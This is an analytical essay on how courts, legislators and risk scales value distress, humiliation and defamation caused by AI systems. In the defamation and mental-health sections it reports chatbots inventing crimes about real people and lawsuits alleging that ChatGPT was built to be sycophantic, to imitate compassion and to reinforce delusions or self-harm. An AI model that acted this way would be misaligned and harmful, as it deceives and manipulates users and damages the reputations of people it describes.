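Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to compensation for "non-material damage", which includes distress. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided the case of an Austrian man who wanted €1,000 because the postal service had used an algorithm to infer that he was likely to support a particular political party. He said the inference had upset him and left him feeling exposed. The court ruled that a breach of the law does not by itself entitle anyone to money, but that someone who suffers damage need not show that it was serious. Later that year, it added that fear of what criminals might do with leaked data can count as damage.

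National courts decide how much to award, and the amounts vary widely. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a leak of data from about 533 million Facebook users. It held that losing control of one's data was damage in itself and suggested that about €100 would be appropriate. In July 2025, a regional court in Leipzig awarded a Facebook user €5,000 because Meta had tracked him on other companies' websites and apps. Under a parallel law for EU institutions, an EU court awarded €400 for an unlawful data transfer.

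The German cases involve different wrongs, so the fiftyfold gap doesn't only reflect disagreement about value. A court might also choose €100 with millions of other possible claimants in mind. About six million of the affected users were in Germany, and at €100 each they could have claimed about €600 million.

A court may also remedy the harm without money. A Latvian consumer agency had published a video in which a character imitated a well-known journalist without his consent. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an apology can be enough if it fully makes up for the damage. The journalist's position is similar to that of someone depicted in an AI fake. If a court orders only an apology in such a case, assessors have no monetary figure to use, even though the court took the harm seriously.

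### People agree on outrage but not on dollars

Sunstein and colleagues recruited 899 people eligible for jury service in Travis County, Texas, to test how consistent awards are. They wrote ten short cases in which an injured customer sued a company, then produced 28 versions by varying the size of the company and, in four cases, the severity of the injury. Each participant judged ten cases and had to assume that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation, so that only punitive damages remained to be set. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was from 0 to 6, another rated how much punishment it deserved on the same scale, and the last named a sum in dollars.

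The researchers simulated juries without deliberation by drawing random groups of 12 answers and treating each group's median as its verdict. For each question, they assembled 60 sets of 28 verdicts and measured how closely one set correlated with another. A correlation of 1 would mean that a case got the same relative result whichever jury heard it.

| Question | Correlation between 12-person juries | Correlation between 30-person juries |
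|---|---|---|
| How outrageous was it? | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| How much punishment? | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| How many dollars? | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Men and women, rich and poor, and people of different ethnic groups ranked the cases for punishment almost identically. Women were somewhat harsher overall, by about half a point on the outrage scale, and harsher still when the victim was a woman. That could matter for sexualised fakes, since Baldocchi reports in *Defective by Design?* that 99% of the people targeted in deepfake pornography are women.

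The researchers blame the dollar scale, which has no upper end and no reference point. Two jurors may agree that a company deserves 5 out of 6, but one translates this into $500,000 and the other into $10 million. Psychologists who ask people to rate loudness or brightness with numbers usually give them a reference value. Jurors don't get one, though the Vento bands provide one for English judges.

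Dollar awards still distinguished the most serious cases from the mildest. For the version that people most wanted to punish, 95% of the simulated juries' awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million, while for one of the mildest they fell between $0 and $1,000. The legal scholar Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues similarly found that real punitive awards are fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale, which compares awards by ratio instead of by dollar difference. Sunstein and colleagues accept this but reply that people win and lose dollars, not logarithms. That objection matters to a company facing a lawsuit, but a risk assessor often needs only the order of magnitude.

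Awards also reflect factors other than the wrong itself. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) found in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, the technical report on the experiment, that the company's size had a pronounced effect on awards. The same humiliation may therefore look more expensive when a large company such as Google caused it.

Deliberation does not make awards more consistent. In a later study of more than 500 mock juries, Kahneman and colleagues found that discussion made large awards much larger and small ones smaller. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of about twenty such experiments, lists greater variability after deliberation among their main findings. Real juries can differ just as much. *Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues, 2002) describes two identical cases against BMW, before the same judge in Alabama, in which one jury awarded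 $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded nothing.

The experiment is limited as evidence about dignity because it covered only punishment for injuries from products. Sunstein and colleagues warn that people might agree less about sexual harassment or racial discrimination. They think the findings extend to awards for libel and emotional distress, which is plausible because those awards also lack a reference point, but they did not test this. Exxon paid for the study while fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, so it had an interest in evidence that juries are erratic. The researchers say Exxon bears no responsibility for their conclusions.

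If the findings carry over, a single award is a poor guide to the monetary value of a humiliation, and the awards that make the news are probably the worst guides. An average of many similar awards would be better. For ranking harms, asking people directly how bad each one is would be better still.

### AI systems that invent crimes

Lawsuits over false statements by AI systems have so far produced almost no monetary figures. The best-known ruling is *Walters v. OpenAI*, from a Georgia state court in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the organisation's money. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

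The court rejected Walters's claim on three grounds, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). ChatGPT had warned Riehl about its limits, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it acted with actual malice. And he had admitted under questioning that the statement did him no harm. He argued that the law should presume damage because the statement accused him of a crime, but the judge held that his admission defeated the presumption.

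Zero was probably a fair valuation here, since the only known reader did not believe the accusation. But OpenAI would have won on the first two grounds even if Walters had lost his radio show because of the accusation. The judge reasoned that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, and that any other rule would make it impossible to run a chatbot without being liable for every error. This argument is about who should bear the loss, however large it is. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to give much guidance for later ones.

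Later claimants have stronger facts. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's chatbots falsely accused him of sexual assault and offered arguments for executing him. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss his case (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026), but did not decide whether Google was liable. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) reports that a Munich court treated Google's AI search summaries as the company's own words and temporarily barred it from linking two publishers to scams.

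The status of three other disputes comes from 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of AI defamation cases up to mid-November 2026.

| Dispute | What the AI system allegedly said | Outcome so far | Published sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | He faced an embezzlement claim | OpenAI won | None |
| Starbuck v. Meta | He took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled; he became an adviser to Meta | None |
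| Starbuck v. Google | He committed sexual assault | Case continues | None |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company | Back in state court | None; the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million |
| Munich publishers v. Google | They were involved in scams | Temporary injunction | None |
| Brian Hood and OpenAI | He went to prison for bribery | He threatened to sue but did not | None |

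The $24.7 million and the $1.5 million that Ashley MacIsaac wants from Google in Canada are both amounts that claimants asked for, and claimants have every reason to start high. It also matters that the largest sum comes from a solar company, which can use its accounts as evidence. ChatGPT said that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for a bribery scandal that he had in fact exposed. An assessor who looked only at judgments would not find his case.

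### Chatbots and users' mental health

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

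AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states rely on consumer protection law. This avoids some obstacles individual victims face, because a state can argue that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety without first proving that the chatbot caused a particular user's breakdown.

Any resulting payment would be a poor measure of distress. The states are seeking court orders, civil penalties and damages, and the penalties depend on the number of violations and the maximum in each state's law. Arizona allows up to $10,000 for a wilful violation and Iowa up to $40,000, even though a teenager may be equally distressed in either state.

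Earlier cases against Meta show how large such sums can become. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the same legal approach won $942 million from the company, and Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) mentions an $18 billion Meta settlement over children's safety. A settlement reflects each side's expectations of a trial, legal costs and bad publicity as well as the harm, but a company would be unlikely to pay billions over a harm it expected courts to value at nothing.

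Private suits could provide better figures because they concern identifiable people. Newsroom America reports dozens of such suits against OpenAI. But many of the most prominent involve suicides, so any award would mainly put a price on a death, a harm that risk assessments can already count. Suits may also end without the amount becoming public. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families, including that of the 14-year-old boy who died after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and did not disclose the terms.

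### A fixed sum for sexual deepfakes

Federal law gives American victims of sexual deepfakes no specific right to damages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them, but Baldocchi points out that it gives victims no money. Some victims have turned to general product liability law. The influencer Ashley St. Clair, for example, is suing xAI, arguing that Grok is a defective product.

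The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill pending in the U.S. Congress, would fix the sum in advance. A victim could claim $150,000 from anyone who knowingly made an intimate fake of them intending to disclose it, disclosed one, or solicited and received one, if that person knew or recklessly ignored that the victim had not consented. The sum would rise to $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could instead claim their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, and courts could add punitive damages. A 2022 federal law already lets people claim $150,000 when someone shares real intimate images of them without their consent.

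The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, but it had still not had a vote in the House of Representatives by 17 November, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). If the House does not pass it before Congress adjourns, supporters will have to start again, warns the campaign group behind Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*

The bill's treatment of labels separates harm to dignity from harm to reputation. A victim could sue even if the image was labeled as fake because, according to the bill's findings, labels do not reduce the harm. But the bill covers only images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from real ones, so an obvious fake would not count, however degrading.

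A figure of $150,000 per image would not be usable in a risk assessment. Multiplied by Grok's estimated 3 million sexualised images, it gives $450 billion, even though many of those images showed people in swimwear and would probably not meet the bill's definition of intimate. Congress would also be choosing a sum large enough to deter individuals and make a lawsuit worthwhile. As Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* notes, the bill creates no liability for the platforms where people share deepfakes, so it would put a price on users' conduct while leaving the company's costs largely unchanged.

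### Using awards in a risk assessment

The amounts that courts and legislators attach to one person's distress or humiliation run from about €100 to $250,000. That range is too wide to serve as a price, but it can still be enough to make some decisions. For example, the EU's registration of exempt AI systems would cost companies up to €148,500 a year. At €100 per wrong, registration would have to prevent 1,485 wrongs a year to justify that maximum. At the bottom of the middle Vento band, it would have to prevent about ten. An official confident that registration prevented thousands of wrongs a year, or none, could decide without knowing which figure was right.

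Awards also help rank harms by severity, as long as they come from one legal system and one kind of claim. The awards in two English discrimination cases give some indication of which harm was worse, but a difference between awards for a German data leak and an American deepfake mostly reflects different legal rules.

Court awards are strongest as evidence that these harms should not be valued at zero. Courts in several countries, working under different laws, have decided that distress and humiliation deserve compensation even when the victim lost no money. When a victim gets nothing, it is often because a rule such as the concrete-harm rule blocked the claim, not because the court found the injury worthless. Assessors therefore can't cite the courts to justify entering zero for such harms.

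Awards cannot show what a typical victim suffers, because the people who win them are unusual. They know who harmed them, can find a lawyer and are suing someone who can pay. The DEFIANCE Act's findings note that deepfake victims may be unable to find out who made the images. Suing over a humiliation also means describing it in public, which is why the bill would let victims use pseudonyms. People with mild injuries rarely sue, so the average award probably overstates the average harm. Total payouts still understate the total harm, because most victims receive nothing.

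Take the invented rule against sexualised fakes, which would prevent 20,000 cases a year and had to deliver $40 million in unpriced benefits to break even. Suppose 200 of the victims would otherwise have sued and won an average of $30,000. If those awards were about right, they account for $6 million. The other 19,800 victims would then have to have suffered, on average:

($40 million − $6 million) ÷ 19,800 ≈ $1,717

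That amount is close to the bottom of the lowest Vento band, which is what an English tribunal would award for the least serious injury to feelings. Officials would still have to judge whether people who never sued were typically hurt at least that much, and court records contain almost nothing about those people.

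## Can severity be graded without money?

In the Texas jury experiment, people agreed much more on how outrageous a company's behaviour was than on how many dollars it should pay. An ordered severity scale relies on that kind of agreement. Raters assign each harm a level, such as minor or severe, without naming a sum. Humiliation and distress could in principle be graded fairly this way. In practice, the grades depend heavily on how the scale's designers describe the levels, because the descriptions determine which harms count as equally bad.

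### How 272 experts graded 24 risks

The June 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, an anonymous survey in several rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming business as usual and then assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by governments and companies to reduce the risk.

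An expert might put 20 points on level 2, 50 on level 3, 20 on level 4 and 10 on level 5. The average level is then:

(0.2 × 2) + (0.5 × 3) + (0.2 × 4) + (0.1 × 5) = 3.2

The scale has ten columns. Five cover physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss and the environment. The others cover toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Five of the ten look like this in shortened form:

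| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content | Human and civil rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to moderately offensive, such as slurs | None to minor inconveniences | None, or a contained leak of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000–1 million | Hate speech or false stories affecting thousands | Significant to severe restrictions on thousands | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
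| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million | Targeted harassment or incitement affecting thousands | Major violations affecting thousands | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–10 billion | Large coordinated attacks, mass radicalisation | Systematic violations affecting up to millions | Data of more than 1 million people, or worse |
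| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Breakdown of society or of shared truth | Abolition of rights, affecting millions across continents | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

None of the scale's ten columns is for psychological harm, dignity or reputation, although the researchers' design notes list psychological harm among the areas they wanted to cover. An expert who expected a chatbot to make a million people miserable had to record this as injuries, bad content or lost rights.

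### The prices inside the scale

Level 1, the lowest severity level, covers everything from no harm to negligible harm. It includes both a family losing $9,000 and a person receiving a string of slurs. Because the level covers a range, this grouping doesn't imply that the researchers considered the two harms equal. But once an expert has chosen level 1, the two cases count the same in every later calculation.

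The boundaries between levels imply more exact prices. For example, harm passes from minor to substantial at $1 million, at the first death, or when a leak affects more than 1,000 people.

| Boundary | Financial loss | Deaths | People in a data leak | Implied price per death | Implied price per person in a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor to substantial | $1 million | 1 | 1,000 | $1 million | $1,000 |
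| Substantial to severe | $100 million | 100 | 1 million | $1 million | $100 |
| Severe to catastrophic | $10–100 billion | 1 million | No number | $10,000–100,000 | None |

The scale therefore contains prices, although nobody seems to have chosen them as prices. They are inconsistent, since a leak is worth a tenth as much per person at the second boundary as at the first. The lower figure is close to the €100 that Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested for losing control of one's data.

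These prices rarely need to be exact, because most levels span a hundredfold range of losses. Someone who thinks a leak does $300 of harm per person would choose the same level as someone who thinks it does $100, unless the total loss is near a boundary between levels.

### Can humiliation reach the top level?

Some intangible harms count as catastrophic, the highest level on this scale, without reference to money or deaths. Examples are the worldwide collapse of democracy and a total surveillance state. Saeri and colleagues suspect that the top level's threshold for such harms is too high. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million listed in the same row.

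The scale handles harms to individuals less well. The sexualised images that users made with Grok could count as level 3 if a rater saw them as targeted harassment, or level 4 if the rater saw them as a systematic violation of rights. Neither these images nor defamation of individuals could reach level 5, however many people were affected, because that level describes the collapse of whole societies and institutions.

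Financial losses, by contrast, can be added together. One of the study's experts pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a $100,000 salary for a year, the total would be catastrophic, even in a future that was going well for society as a whole. The scale has no equivalent way to total a million ruined reputations. Its designers could have provided one by including a count of people in the description of the top level, as they did for lower levels in the privacy column.

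### What the experts concluded

The experts ranked false information, an intangible risk, fifth of 24 for severity. Its average score was 3.44, barely below the 3.49 for dangerous capabilities, which ranked first. The gap was wider for catastrophe, which the experts gave a 12.8% chance for false information and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Even with mitigations, they gave all 24 risks, including intangible ones such as toxic content and discrimination, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

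The experts' written comments show that some of them based high severity ratings on money and deaths. One justified a high rating for false information by citing the roughly $10 billion a year that scams cost Australia. Another, writing about the loss of a shared reality, put the cost of the war in Ukraine at perhaps a trillion dollars. A third, writing about overreliance, cited the cost of court filings containing invented cases. At least one expert used an intangible column, rating disinformation under democratic norms. The researchers published only a selection of comments, so we can't tell how common each approach was.

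Converting harms into dollars raised these ratings, because false information can have very expensive consequences. It would raise ratings for humiliation much less, because humiliation usually isn't so costly. The study's risk list, set out in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, puts humiliating and sexual imagery in the same category as fraud and scams, so the study can't show how the conversion affected ratings for humiliation. One expert who rated that category as catastrophic based the rating on financial scams alone.

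Overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on AI, is a clearer sign that the severity scale may miss something. It ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them, but twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that people may worry more about familiar risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale may not capture everything they worry about. The two questions also went to different groups, since only experts on overreliance rated its severity.

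The study's researchers also asked experts about the welfare of AI systems. This harm had no column of its own, so the researchers told the experts to adapt the one on human rights. The experts found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The researchers left the results out of their main figures and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a sign that the risk was unimportant. Psychological harm has no column either, so its influence on the ratings deserves similar caution.

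### Where the columns come from

The researchers adapted their scale partly from the framework by Hoffmann and Frase at CSET, the Georgetown research centre. That framework divides harms into tangible ones, which people can observe and verify, and intangible ones, which nobody can observe directly or which have no material effect. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) notes that separating the two is harder than it first appears. For instance, a doctor can observe the physical symptoms of a panic attack but knows of the fear behind it only from what the patient reports.

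Designers can add missing categories of harm, as MIT did with its incident tracker. It added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true). The tracker now has 13 categories, each with five severity levels, and none requires putting a price on the harm.

The UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights judge a harm's severity by how grave it is (scale), how many people it affects (scope), and whether anyone can restore the victims to their earlier position (irremediability). In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing AI systems that uses much the same test. Assessors study the system's context, consult the people it may affect, judge the severity and probability of each harm, plan how to reduce it, and repeat the process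 as the system changes. Gasiola and colleagues cite HUDERIA among the works that treat probability as secondary when rights are at stake.

Under this test, a single sexualised fake is grave and hard to undo, but it affects only one person. UN guidance from 2012 explains that a harm can be severe on one of the three criteria alone, so one victim can be enough. The Delphi scale's columns for content and for rights, by contrast, refer to thousands of people even at the minor level. A false accusation that the accuser quickly withdraws would be easier to remedy but might still be grave.

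The drawback of requiring only one criterion is that a great many harms count as severe. An organisation that can't deal with them all at once still has to decide which comes first, and the test has no formula for comparing one grave injury with a thousand moderate ones.

### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act uses words rather than levels in its fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance must carry one out before they first use most high-risk systems. Like the other rules for these systems, the duty will not apply until December 2027. The assessment must describe:

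1. how the organisation will use the system;
2. for how long and how often;
3. which groups of people it is likely to affect;
4. what specific harms those groups may suffer;
5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

A city that uses AI to decide who gets social benefits would therefore have to consider whether the system might humiliate applicants, even though humiliation has no price. But the Act doesn't prescribe a severity scale or a level of harm at which the city must abandon the system, so two cities could describe the same humiliation in the same words and make opposite decisions. The duty to carry out an assessment also wouldn't apply to a private social network with an image generator like Grok.

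The Act's definition of a serious incident works more like a threshold. Providers of high-risk systems must report an incident to the authorities if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

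Harm to health, property or the environment has to be serious, but the wording sets no such condition for a breach of rights. One unlawfully discriminatory hiring decision could therefore qualify even though a small fire would not. Distress may count as harm to health, since Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Act's recitals include psychological health. Humiliation that is neither illegal nor damaging to health would not count.

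This definition gives much more weight to dignity than the death and property thresholds in company frameworks and California law do. But meeting it only triggers a report, whereas those thresholds help determine which models a company must restrict.

 It only triggers a report, whereas those thresholds help determine which models a company must restrict.

### Ranking harms by order alone

Two studies rank types of harm using recorded incidents and ordered levels, with no prices at all. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, used 816 expert annotations of incidents in AIAAIC, a public database of AI controversies. Each annotation names a type of harm and the group that suffered it. The researchers put nine groups in order of severity, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top, and gave each type of harm a score between 0 and 1. Their formula, which they define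 as the area under a curve, simplifies to:

score = (average rank of the affected groups − 0.5) ÷ number of groups

If half the victims of a harm were users (rank 6) and half belonged to vulnerable groups (rank 7), its score would be (6.5 − 0.5) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.67. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical harm and psychological harm, at 0.73 each. Reputational harm scored 0.67, and financial harm scored lowest, at 0.51.

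The score reflects who suffered rather than how badly, so it is less useful than it seems for grading harms without a price. A trivial harm to the general public scores higher than the destruction of an artist's career. Vei and colleagues call their order of groups illustrative, and they found that the ranking of harms hardly changed after up to five swaps between neighbouring groups. But across every possible order of the groups, the score for reputational harm ranged from 0.23 to 0.76, so the result holds only for people who roughly accept the original order.

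*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from MIT's tracker, using an export with the original ten categories. This time the ratings describe the harm itself. For direct harm, malicious content scored highest at 0.359, ahead of civil rights and privacy, while physical harm came seventh at 0.273. On the tracker's scale, where 1 is negligible, these scores correspond to average ratings of about 1.65 and 1.14.

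The averages are so low because most incidents involve no harm of any given type, and the tracker counts the absence of a harm as negligible harm. Malicious content may therefore rank first because it is common, not because a typical case is worse than a typical injury.

The same study then combined direct, indirect and inferred harm in a version of the Gini index, which economists normally use to measure how unequally people share income. Here it measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the five levels. The order almost reversed:

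| Ranking | First | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Vei and colleagues, by group affected | Political and economic | Financial and business |
| Giudici and colleagues, direct severity | Malicious content | Environmental |
| Giudici and colleagues, combined concentration | Environmental | Malicious content |

Environmental harm ranked first on the combined index, with a score of 0.461, because the tracker recorded almost none of it. The score would have been 0.462 if every incident had been negligible, and the same if every incident had been catastrophic, because the index doesn't depend on which severity level the incidents are on. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't mean greater absolute severity, but they still suggest that it may help identify priorities. The ranking of direct severity is more useful for that purpose.

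### What ranks cannot do

Many organisations multiply a rank for probability by a rank for severity. A likely but minor harm might score 4 × 2 = 8, and an unlikely but severe one 2 × 4 = 8. Suppose the first is an 80% chance of losing $500,000 and the second a 20% chance of losing $1 billion. The expected losses are $400,000 and $200 million, a 500-fold difference between two risks with the same score.

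Averages have the same problem. A risk that is equally likely to be negligible or catastrophic has an average level of 3, the same as a risk that is certain to be substantial. On the Delphi scale, the first risk has an expected financial loss of at least $50 billion, and the second has one of at most $100 million. The formula in *AI Harmonics* also averages ranks, so it treats the steps between groups as equal even though its designers wanted to rely only on order.

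One defence of averaging severity levels is that the steps in the Delphi scale's financial column are mostly hundredfold, so an average level is roughly an average order of magnitude. This is reasonable for money, but nobody knows whether the step from hate speech to targeted harassment is equally large.

A better reply is to compare risks using only the order of the severity levels. If risk A is more likely than risk B to reach level 2 or above, and the same is true for levels 3, 4 and 5, then A is worse whatever numbers are assigned to the levels. If A is more likely to be catastrophic but less likely to be at least substantial, the order alone can't show which risk is worse. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the Delphi study, publishes the experts' average split across the levels, so readers can make these comparisons themselves.

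Raters also disagree. Vei and colleagues cite research in which curators of an incident database gave the same incident different severity ratings, and people labelling nearly identical tweets couldn't agree whether they were hateful or merely offensive. In the Delphi study, experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe. But pricing harms would probably increase disagreement, as it did in the jury experiment. People can agree that an injury is worse than a financial loss, and a financial loss worse than an inconvenience, without agreeing how much worse.

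### One case, two sets of cut points

The thresholds between severity levels can decide the result. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic level for financial loss at $10 billion. After six people tested the survey, the researchers raised the figure to $100 billion, partly because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level. Their main finding is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but they acknowledge that small changes to the level descriptions could move individual risks across that 10% line.

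Take an invented case in which someone uses an AI tool to make sexualised fakes of 800 women at a university. Nobody dies, and the women lose $600,000 between them in wages and medical bills. On the Delphi scale, the financial loss is minor. An assessor who wants to grade the humiliation as well adds a column for degrading treatment and considers two sets of cut points:

| Level | Set A: people degraded | Set B: people degraded |
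|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | None |
| Minor | 1–1,000 | 1–10 |
| Substantial | 1,001–1 million | 11–500 |
| Severe | More than 1 million | 501–100,000 |
| Catastrophic | No number | More than 100,000 |

The case is minor under set A and severe under set B. If the university acts only on harms that are at least substantial, it intervenes under set B but not under set A, though the facts are the same.

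Set A copies the numbers in the Delphi scale's privacy column, so it is consistent with an existing standard. But a sexualised fake is usually worse than a leaked address, which is a reason to set the cut points lower. Set B does that, perhaps too aggressively. Physical harm becomes severe at 100 deaths, so at that boundary set B treats about five degraded people as equivalent to one death, while set A requires 10,000. Many people would find five too low, and some would find 10,000 too high.

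The assessor can limit this problem by publishing the cut points before looking at any cases and by checking whether moving them changes the grade. Lowering set A's first boundary from 1,000 to 500 would change this case's grade to substantial. A case with 5,000 victims would be at least substantial under both sets, so the university could act without choosing between them.

A severity scale without money still requires the assessor to compare humiliation with death, because both have to share a row. The assessor could avoid the comparison by keeping the columns separate and grading humiliations only against other humiliations, but that wouldn't help a university choose between tackling the fakes and tackling a dangerous laboratory when it can afford only one.

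## Should these harms be given a price?

Legal scholars, economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether public bodies should use money to compare harms as different as humiliation and death. Some would price the protection of dignity and the prevention of distress like any other benefit. Others would have officials describe these harms precisely without pricing them. A third group would rule out certain wrongs no matter how much anyone gained from them.

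### Pricing, describing and forbidding

In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Posner and Sunstein (2017) make the case for pricing these harms. They give the example of Sam, who donates $1,000 a year to a charity that protects dolphins from fishing nets. When nets kill dolphins, the dolphins suffer, which is bad whether or not anyone minds, and Sam is unhappy. The amount Sam would pay to prevent the deaths measures only his own loss. Posner and Sunstein want agencies to count that loss and to consider the dolphins as well. They argue that an agency that ignores Sam's loss treats people's moral concerns as worthless, so its rules will be too weak and courts might even strike them down as arbitrary.

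Strangers may be appalled by sexualised fakes, but the women pictured are the ones directly harmed. An analyst who surveys the general public about fakes will mostly learn what strangers would pay to prevent them.

The US Justice Department did roughly this for its rule on prison rape. According to Posner and Sunstein, it used a survey in which the public valued preventing a rape at about $310,000. It also looked at legal compensation, which came to about $480,000 for an adult and $675,000 for a juvenile. The survey had asked about victims outside prison, and the department declined to assume that the public cares less about prisoners and lower the figure accordingly.

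In *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, the legal scholar Rachel Bayefsky argues that putting a price on dignity is a mistake. She points out that dignity is hard to separate from the goods that come with it. If wheelchair users would pay more than five cents a visit for an accessible toilet, nobody can tell how much of that is for dignity and how much for safety. She also worries that officials would reuse a price in settings where dignity means something different. They might, for example, apply a figure from a rule on toilets to a rule on prisons. Her main objection is that a price gives dignity the wrong kind of value, even if the amount is generous.

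As an alternative, Bayefsky proposes "qualitative specificity", in which officials describe in words what the affront to dignity is and how grave it is in the case at hand. In assessing an image generator, they might explain that strangers could use it to turn a schoolgirl's photograph into a fake nude, that her classmates would see the result, and that she could never be sure every copy had been removed. This is much more useful than saying that the product "may affect human dignity", and it gives the public something definite to dispute.

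Bayefsky's approach still lets an agency weigh unpriced dignity against a cost in dollars. A sceptic will say that this sets a price anyway, since an agency that spends $10 million to spare 1,000 people a humiliation has valued each at $10,000 or more. Bayefsky replies that an explicit price makes the trade look complete, whereas an agency that decides against protecting dignity should acknowledge that something was lost. That is a good reason to word such decisions carefully, but it doesn't help an official decide whether $10 million is too much.

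Other critics object to trading such harms against money at all. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people properly value different things in different ways. In her view, money suits things we merely use, but people are owed respect, and what someone would pay as a consumer may not reflect what they think a society should allow. The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling made a similar case about life, health and nature in their 2004 book *Priceless*. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2007) also attacked Sunstein's simplest argument for willingness to pay, which he sets in an imaginary city called Paretoville. Its residents are well informed, self-interested and asocial, so they poorly represent people who are upset by what happens to strangers.

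Limits of this kind needn't be absolute. Steven Kelman, a Harvard scholar who attacked cost-benefit analysis in 1981, treated rights as presumptions that override ordinary interests but may have to give way to other rights. In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the lawyer James DeLong replied that the number of people affected matters even when rights conflict. He imagines one pollution rule that lets one asthmatic stay in a city but puts 1,000 people out of work, and another that lets 1,000 asthmatics stay and puts one person out of work. If clean air and work are both rights, Kelman's test is which has more moral importance, and the answer would seem to be the same for both rules.

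A limit works best when lawmakers can define the forbidden act and few people have a good reason to commit it, as with the EU's ban on nudification apps. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to limit because there is no single act to forbid and many of the same conversations do people good. Someone has to decide how much dependence is acceptable, and a limit does little to help with that decision.

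### What would you pay?

Few people buy protection from humiliation on its own, so economists who wanted to price it would normally have to use a survey method called contingent valuation. Researchers describe a change, such as a law that would halve the number of sexualised fakes, and a way of paying for it, such as a higher tax. They then ask people how much they would pay, or whether they would pay a specific amount, which varies between respondents. If the average is £4 a year and the country has 50 million adults, the law's benefit is £200 million a year.

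Such answers tend to be too high when people consider one problem at a time. Posner and Sunstein imagine a survey that finds the average American willing to pay $5 a year to protect fish in the Atlantic, or more than $1 billion in total. If 1,000 other regulations got the same answer, each person would apparently be willing to spend $5,000 a year on moral causes. The median American household income was then about $56,000, and the median charitable donation was about $2,520. Actual donations are no better a guide, because people may give little to a cause unless they know others will contribute too.

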